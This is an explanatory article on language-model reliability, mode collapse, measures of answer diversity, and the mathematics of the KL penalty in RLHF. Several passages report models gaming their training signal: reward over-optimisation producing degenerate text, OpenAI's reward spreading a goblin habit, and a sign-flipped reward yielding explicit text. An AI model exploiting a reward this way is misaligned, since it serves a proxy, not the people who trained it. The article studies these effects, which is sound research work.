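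The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model declines to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested GPT-5.4-nano on formal logic problems, of which it solved 61.9%. When the prompt offered "unknown" as an option, the model chose it on 69.4% of problems that had an answer, so it must have declined some that it could solve. If one model gives fewer wrong answers than another, it may therefore just be declining more often, with no gain in knowledge and some loss of usefulness.

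### Getting it right every time

Most benchmarks score a single attempt at each task. Someone who relies on a model for the same kind of job every day also needs to know whether it will keep succeeding. The relevant measure is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed, unlike pass@k, which requires only one success per task.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) counts a success only when a model handles all ten requests in a set of similar ones. For instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5's score fell from 96% on the ordinary measure to 88% on the stricter one. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83% to 40%. GPT-5 was much more dependable, and its lead was wider on the stricter measure. If failures occurred at random, the stricter scores would be about 66% and 16%, so both models' failures must be concentrated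 on certain requests.

The picture is less encouraging for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they switched off deliberate randomness. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as

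$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero.

Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the research tasks. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, and they committed fewer violations, such as issuing the wrong refund. Consistency changed little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

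A model that fails a task every time also gets a consistency score of 1, so a weak model can look consistent, and a better one can lose points when it begins to succeed on some attempts. A low score is still a problem for a user who wants to leave an agent unattended, but it doesn't show that larger models fail more often. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each.

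The problem also occurs outside agents of this kind. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on another run. A single-run test could have ranked them among the best.

The gap between sometimes and usually succeeding also affects time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of work. Its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes, and it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. Real success rates may not follow this pattern.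 METR's horizons mainly describe long software tasks, so they don't give a failure rate for everyday requests.

### Do errors become more random?

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a developer can find the fault and correct it. Scattered errors are harder to anticipate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by sampling at least 30 answers to most questions and splitting the error into

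$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Incoherence here means variance's share of the total error.

Across science questions, software tasks and other tests, this share rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so to control for difficulty, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more random.

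Researchers tested Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, with the fastest improvement on the hardest questions. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy.

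A larger model can therefore make fewer errors even though those errors are more random. For example, a small model with a bias term of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 25%. If a larger model has a bias term of 0.10 and the same variance, its total error falls to 0.20 but its error-incoherence rises to 50%.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, goes further and claims that larger models are less reliable. It compares models from three families with a stronger model. The larger models had a knowledge gap up to 7 times smaller at the start of an answer, but their quality declined up to 39 times faster within the answer. This could be consistent with the results on cleaned benchmarks, because most of those questions have one short correct answer, which leaves less room for one mistake to lead to others.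 The factor of 39 measures how much faster quality declines, not how many false statements a reader would find in a typical long answer.

Users can reduce random errors by asking the same question several times and combining the answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's predictions over several attempts, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. This works for a question with a fixed set of answers but is much less practical for an agent, because its first attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

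## What does mode collapse look like, and how is it measured?

When a request has many acceptable answers, such as naming a kitten or opening a story, a model can fail by giving almost the same one every time. The opposite fault is giving different answers to a question that has one right answer.

Researchers already used the term "mode collapse" for a similar fault in older image generators. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus applied it to language models. Segerie's definition, published two months later, followed janus's almost word for word.

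### The random-number tests

janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The first, davinci, was a base model, and it spread its probability fairly evenly over the numbers, with a slight preference for 42. The second, text-davinci-002, was tuned to follow instructions and strongly favoured 97. When janus tried other prompts, its favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. An even spread over 101 numbers would give each of them about 1%. Even when the prompt described the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number.

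The post's original title attributed these results to RLHF, but OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had scored highly. janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the same month and changed the post's title. The observations still stand, but as evidence about fine-tuning on selected samples.

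Some answers were even more predictable than the random numbers. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no single answer and that individuals had to decide for themselves. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. janus then changed some words partway through the reply and let the model continue. After most small changes, the model returned to the same ending, in one case word for word. janus called such endings attractors and found none like them in the base model.

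Questions and instructions were the most likely prompts to have this effect, perhaps because they resembled the tuning data. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter printing a random number, the results were fairly evenly distributed, more so than davinci's. So the tuned model could still produce a spread of numbers, but it rarely did when asked in ordinary language.

Raising the sampling temperature did little to relieve mode collapse in janus's tests. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. At 1.4, janus saw little difference in the answers. At 1.9, the answers still followed the usual pattern at first but soon turned into nonsense.

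Suppose a model gives one next word a probability of 99% and a sensible alternative 0.99%, and splits the last 0.01% evenly among 50,000 tokens that make no sense in context. At a temperature of 1.4, the top word still has 94%. At 1.9 it falls to 41%, but the nonsensical tokens together have 55% and the sensible alternative has less than 4%. Raising the temperature shifts probability towards unlikely words whether or not they make sense, so it can't simply undo this kind of collapse.

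### The role of RLHF

The correction did not entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. A commenter replied that Jan Leike of OpenAI had described the source of the highly rated samples as a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their patterns from the samples. Leike did not say in that answer how OpenAI had trained them.

An earlier OpenAI model provides more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus that a team there had accidentally overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story the model was given to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started a new story about a wedding.

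text-davinci-002 had different favourites for different prompts, whereas a single pattern took over all of this model's stories. The account is second-hand, though, and the team tested only fiction prompts. The reward also measured cheerfulness, not which answers people preferred. The story therefore illustrates what over-optimisation can do and says little about the usual effect of RLHF.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (March 2023) compared the two kinds of training more directly in a small test of three related OpenAI models: the base model code-davinci-002, the fine-tuned text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On janus's first random-number prompt, the RLHF model lacked text-davinci-002's strong bias towards 97. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two.

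The researchers also tried a story prompt on which text-davinci-002 had repeatedly made a character leave. The older base model davinci also made a character leave in six of ten completions, although they ran it at a temperature of 0.3, which itself reduces variety. They suggested that the KL penalty might explain the RLHF model's result, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

This is reasonable evidence that janus's examples were not specific to RLHF. However, it covers only one RLHF model and a handful of prompts, which is too little to show that RLHF leaves variety intact. The researchers acknowledged that GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning was evidence to the contrary.

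### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can give a model a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a detailed account of how this happened to ChatGPT, which began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

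The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where the mentions were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

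The instructions were only part of the cause. OpenAI had also used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without either word.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI believes that some of the model's answers containing goblins were then reused in the data for later supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to produce more of them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples, and further checks also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

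OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction not to talk about goblins, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

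The audit is convincing evidence that the reward contributed to the increase. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from the playful instructions or the recycled data.

The goblin habit falls well short of full mode collapse, in which most of the acceptable alternatives disappear. Suppose that "goblin" had appeared in one answer in 1,000. A rise of 175% would take it to 2.75 in 1,000, and the other 997 answers could be as varied as before. The reward also favoured the creatures, whereas a collapsed model may have settled on one of several answers that score almost equally well. OpenAI could track the goblins by counting a word, but detecting a general loss of variety requires comparing whole sets of answers.

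### Counting distinct answers

The simplest measure is entropy. Its exponential is the effective number of answers, which is 2 for an even split between "Pebble" and "Misty", 1.38 for a 90/10 split, and 50 for a policy that chooses evenly among 50 names.

The March 2023 test measured the entropy of the next token. That works for random numbers, because a single token gives the whole answer, but it can miss sameness in longer text. One reply made this objection using the wedding-party model, whose stories might vary as much as any others from word to word but all ended the same way.

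The entropy of whole answers depends on what counts as a different answer. Suppose a model replies "Pebble", "How about Pebble?" and "I'd call her Pebble" equally often. The effective number of answers (the exponential of the entropy) is 3 if we count different replies but 1 if we count different names.

Researchers can deal with this by grouping answers that have the same meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did when they measured calibration. Another common approach uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers and gives texts on similar subjects similar lists. The similarity between two texts is usually close to 1 if they say much the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, which researchers average over many pairs of answers.

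Some measures count repeated words or phrases, regardless of meaning. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) explains that others count the different opinions in a set of answers, using a model trained to recognise whether one statement follows from or contradicts another.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, combines similarity with an effective number. Take n answers, put the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n table K, and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n. The score is

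$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and can be read as the shares of different kinds of answer. If all n answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If the answers have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

For two answers that each appear half the time and have similarity s, the eigenvalues that affect the score are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Suppose "Pebble" has a similarity of 0 to "Misty" and 0.8 to "Stone". An even split between "Pebble" and "Stone" has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so it scores the same as a 90/10 split between "Pebble" and "Misty". The table compares the measures, where average distance is the average over two independent draws from the policy.

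| Answers | Entropy (nats) | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Pebble" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Pebble" 90%, "Misty" 10% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 1.38 |
| "Pebble" 50%, "Stone" 50% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| "Pebble" 50%, "Misty" 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Four unrelated names, equally often | 1.39 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Eight unrelated names, equally often | 2.08 | 0.88 | 8 |

Entropy gives "Pebble" and "Stone" the same score as "Pebble" and "Misty" because it ignores meaning. Average distance takes meaning into account, but it hardly increases when four names become eight, a criticism Friedman and Dieng make of average similarity in general. The Vendi score doubles in that case, as most people would expect, but its quality depends on the similarities used to calculate it.

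The effective number also depends on whether we pool answers across prompts. Suppose that one model always names a grey kitten "Pebble" and a ginger one "Marmalade", while another picks between the two names at random every time. With the answers to both prompts pooled, each model has an effective number of 2. Within each prompt, the first model has an effective number of 1 and the second still has 2. Someone who asks the first model for another suggestion gets the same name again, even though its names suit the kittens better. A third model that answers "Pebble" to both prompts scores 1 either way, much like the wedding-party model.

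The same distinction applies to groups of models. If 25 models each give only one name, and every model's name is different, no single model shows any variety, but a user can get 25 names by trying them all. If they all give the same name, switching models doesn't help.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured both kinds of sameness. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots and chose 100 of them for testing. In the main experiment, 25 models answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, with the least likely tokens excluded.

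Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers matched word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, both described phone cases with the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page.

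The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a larger one centred on "time is a river" and a smaller one on variations of "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the second group. They gave almost the same request to 43 models from the wider set that Jiang and colleagues had tested, collected 2,150 answers, and used a language model to record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The two-dimensional plot had probably made the pattern of answers look simpler than it was. In similar plots that Schaeffer and colleagues made from newer models' answers, two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the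 variation.

This correction makes the concentration on a single metaphor look stronger. It also shows that an effective number can mislead. Among the newer models' answers that offered just one metaphor, 85% used rivers and the rest were scattered over several less common images. The effective number for these answers was 1.86, which could easily suggest two main ideas. Time was also one of the subjects with the least varied answers, out of the 12 that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

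Their more important objection is that the baseline is too low. Jiang and colleagues reported similarities of 0.1–0.2 for answers to different requests, but two metaphors about time share a subject, a language and usually a length even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas more than this baseline would predict, but the gap is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

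A fairer baseline would be human answers to the same requests, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that answers from different model families were more alike than human answers in almost every language tested. The eight exceptions all involved one of two tiny models, Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, whose output in languages other than English was incoherent. Incoherent text scores well on a measure of variety, so researchers also have to check the quality of the answers.

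### Same meaning, different form

Embeddings also miss much of what people notice when they compare two answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form (how they were written). Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and 0.14 with those for form, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance. Matching the answers sentence by sentence had a higher correlation with the ratings for meaning, at 0.61. The ratings for form depended more on features such as lists, headings and length.

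Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models on 279 open-ended requests, using 25 measures of similarity. To put these on one scale, they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same request. D_inter is the average distance when the two answers come from different models, and D_random is the average distance between answers picked at random from all models and requests. N is 1 if answers from two models are as similar as two answers from one model, and 0 if they are no more similar than random answers. The table gives four of the results.

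| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Switching models makes little difference to the overall meaning of an answer. It changes the wording a good deal more, and models differ most in how they open and close an answer. Trying a second model may therefore help someone who wants a different style much more than someone who wants a new idea. N gives only a rough ranking, because the random pairs are a weaker baseline for features that hardly depend on the request.

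The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings to compare three years of releases and found a significant fall in variety, which they took as a sign that models may be converging. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. When they used embeddings, the average distance between different models' answers fell by 10%, but when they matched answers sentence by sentence, it rose by 9.6%. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them.

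Repetition within a single model increased more consistently. On 17 of the 22 measures with a significant change, a model's answers to the same request became more alike. The models in each family also changed in size and design over those years, and Qiu and colleagues tested mostly small models, so the trend can't be attributed to RLHF or any other single cause.

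## What does the KL penalty do, and how is its strength set?

The KL penalty lowers the policy's score for answers that it makes more likely than the reference model does. Together, the reward and the penalty determine a single best policy for every prompt. The formula for that policy is simple, but developers can't use it to work out what β, the strength of the penalty, should be.

### Why developers added the penalty

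The idea of a KL penalty is older than RLHF. KL control is a branch of control theory in which a system maximises a reward while staying close to a given starting policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor* (2016), with rewards based partly on rules of music theory. They first trained a model to predict sequences from data, then improved it with reinforcement learning while keeping it close to the original. They maximised the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. Dividing the RLHF objective by β gives the same expression, with β in place of c.

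Ziegler and colleagues adopted the method for language models in 2019. They used the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were valid. They also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive. The penalty also acted as an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many answers.

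The paper includes samples from a model rewarded by a classifier of Amazon reviews and trained without the penalty. Given a story excerpt ending "He had given her so much and she", the original model continued "had been unable to give it back." The model trained without the penalty produced "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" in both samples shown. A model trained with only an entropy bonus gave two different continuations, but both were also nonsense.

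Rewriting the KL divergence shows why the entropy bonus wasn't enough:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here H is the policy's entropy. Subtracting the first term rewards any kind of variety, even if the text is nonsense. The second term penalises answers that are improbable under the reference model, which keeps the text readable.

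The KL penalty protects fluency better than variety because it penalises nonsense much more heavily than dropping a good answer. If the reference model splits evenly between "Pebble" and "Misty", a policy that never outputs "Misty" has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats. A policy that half the time outputs a string with a reference probability of one in a million has a divergence of about 6.2 nats.

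The KL penalty helps keep text fluent, but it doesn't protect quality in any other sense. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once reversed the sign of the reward but left the model tied to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent language, whatever the starting text.

By the time of InstructGPT in 2022, the main concern was over-optimisation of the reward model. Its symptoms can look similar. Manning's edition of Lambert's textbook lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and stray special characters among the signs of over-optimisation.

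### Training on ordinary text

InstructGPT also had a second form of regularisation. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model to predict ordinary text of the kind used to build the base model. To the penalised objective they added

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

where z is a passage of ordinary text and γ sets the weight of the extra term. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, quotes their reason, which was to fix "performance regressions on public NLP datasets". RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

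The KL penalty can miss this kind of damage because it measures drift only on the policy's own answers to the training prompts. If those prompts rarely ask for a translation, the model can become worse at translating while the penalty stays small. Predicting ordinary text exercises a wider range of skills. It also trains the model to match that text, whereas the KL penalty keeps it close to the SFT model, so the two terms can conflict.

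Developers sometimes add a similar term, an ordinary prediction loss on the preferred answer, to DPO. DPO alone only has to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and it can do this while making both less likely. The added loss keeps the preferred answer's probability high. Lambert regards most such additions as temporary fixes that developers use to stabilise one model and drop from the next.

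### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the reward and the KL penalty combine into one average over the policy's answers:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

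Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the reference model cancels out and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and traces it to earlier work on control and statistical inference.

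Suppose a reference model names a grey kitten "Smoky" 70% of the time, "Pebble" 25% and "Thimble" 5%, and the reward model scores the names 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the three weights are 0.70 × 1, 0.25 × 2.72 and 0.05 × 20.1, or 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing each by their total of 2.38 gives the third row of the table.

| Policy | "Smoky" | "Pebble" | "Thimble" | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
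|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best at β = 10 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| Best at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Best at β = 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The reward has little effect on the model's choice of name at β = 10 but almost entirely determines it at β = 0.1. "Thimble" becomes the most likely name once β falls below about 1.14. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability, however high its reward.

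Real training only approximates this policy. Ziegler and colleagues could check how closely in the Amazon-review experiment because they knew the reward exactly. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the highest reward possible at each level of KL divergence. After training on two million continuations, the standard amount in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below this estimated maximum. Longer training closed most of the gap. Both β and the length of training therefore affect how far a policy drifts.

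### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula using Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The best policy has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence term.

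The reading is exact when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the reference model tells two jokes equally often, and the probability of being inoffensive is 90% for the first and 30% for the second. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β is 1, the best policy tells the first joke 75% of the time. This is also the probability that the reference model told the first joke, given that the joke it told was inoffensive.

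A larger β gives the evidence less weight. At β = 0.5, the formula squares both chances, as if two independent judges had each found the joke inoffensive, and the first joke's share rises to 90%. At β = 2, it falls to 63%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise states that a strong penalty means a modest update.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, and that the penalty is more than a fix added to reinforcement learning. Maximising reward alone makes a model degenerate, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. Their view also separates two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. Developers could also skip the training and sample from the target another way, for instance by drawing answers from the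 reference model until one is acceptable.

The argument explains well why a penalty belongs in the objective, but it takes the reward as given. If the reward model scores a vague answer too highly, the mistake counts as evidence like any other. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives limited guidance on settings such as β. The account doesn't explain Anthropic researchers' 2022 finding that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

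### How training code computes the penalty

Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers. It runs each answer through the policy and the reference model and takes the log ratio of the probabilities they give each token. If the policy gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 and the reference model gave them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.4, the log ratios would be 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The log ratio for the whole answer would be their sum, 1.39.

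This simple estimate goes by the name K1. It is right on average but noisy, and it is negative for any answer that the policy gives less often than the reference model does. A popular alternative, K3, is never negative. With ρ for the reference probability divided by the policy's probability, the two are

$$\text{K1} = -\log \rho, \qquad \text{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

The mean of ρ is 1, so the extra ρ − 1 term averages to zero. Suppose the reference model gives "Pebble" and "Misty" a 50% chance each, and the policy has moved to 60/40.

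| Estimator | If the sample is "Pebble" | If the sample is "Misty" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 |
| K3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.020 |

K3 is much less noisy here because both of its values are close to the true KL. This advantage shrinks as the policies move apart, and at 90/10 K3 is slightly noisier than the other estimator.

The code can then include the estimate in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training directly minimises by adjusting the model. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, making it part of each answer's score. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, instead adds K3 to the loss.

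The choice matters because the true slope of the KL divergence has two parts. For an estimator k,

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k\, \nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction and rate of change as the model's parameters change. The first part is the change in the estimate for answers already sampled. The second comes from the change in which answers the policy samples. Putting the estimate in the loss captures only the first part, and putting it in the reward captures only the second. An estimator can therefore have the right average and still push the policy the wrong way.

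### What biased gradients do to training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, used a program to check the answers, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

The table pairs their results with a calculation for the kitten prompt, where the reference model is 50/50 and the policy has drifted to 90/10 in favour of "Pebble". A positive number means that the penalty lowers the probability of "Pebble". The correct value is 2.20.

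| Estimator and position | Average push in the kitten example | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds random noise to training. Llama became unstable in this setup at every value of β except 0.1.

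Using K3 in the reward is worse because it pushes the policy away from the reference model. K3 is large for answers that the policy has made too rare, so at 90/10 it is 0.14 for "Pebble" and 2.39 for "Misty". Subtracting it from the reward lowers the score of "Misty" more, which makes "Misty" rarer still. K1 for "Misty" is −1.61, so subtracting it raises the score of "Misty", as a penalty on drift should.

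When K3 is used as a loss term, its gradient points in the right direction but has the wrong size. It equals the gradient of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, which is close to the correct gradient when the policy is near the reference model and steeper further away.

Of the two stable set-ups, K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on university-level science questions that it hadn't trained on. Llama's gains were about 16% in mathematics and 4% in science. Shah and colleagues recommend unbiased gradients as the default, and adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss also produces them.

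The instabilities are strong evidence against K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward. The comparison between the two stable set-ups is harder to interpret, because lower values of β gave better results with both, and K3 in the loss can act as a stronger penalty at the same β, as the kitten example shows. Some of K1's advantage may therefore come from a weaker penalty rather than the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and drift in both kinds of model but could not explain the difference in performance.

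They also trained models asynchronously, a common way to save time in which the answers come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy. None of the four combinations has an unbiased gradient in that setting, but the same two remained stable.

### Choosing β

Segerie complained that the choice of β "feels arbitrary". The derivation partly supports him, because it gives the best policy for any β but no reason to prefer one value. β is the number of points of reward that offset one nat of divergence, and a point of reward has no fixed meaning.

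In the formula for the best policy, r and β appear only as the ratio r/β. If a new reward model scored the three kitten names 0, 10 and 30 instead of 0, 1 and 3, β would have to rise from 1 to 10 to give the same policy. A developer who kept β at 1 would get "Thimble" nearly every time, even though the ranking of the names hadn't changed.

Ziegler and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers. With a β of 0.1, each nat of divergence then subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation from the reward. Even so, they used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

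Setting β = 1 can make the policy reproduce the spread of opinion among labellers. In the first kitten example, three in four labellers preferred "Pebble" to "Misty", which gave a gap of 1.1 between the two names' scores. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both names equal probability, the best policy says "Pebble" 75% of the time. This match disappears when the reference model favours one name or the rewards have been rescaled. The setting would be sensible for someone who wanted this match, but developers usually want better answers than that.

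Rewards in RLVR have a fixed scale, usually 0 or 1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. At the lower values the penalty barely limits how strongly the policy should favour correct answers, so the length of training and the speed of each update matter more.

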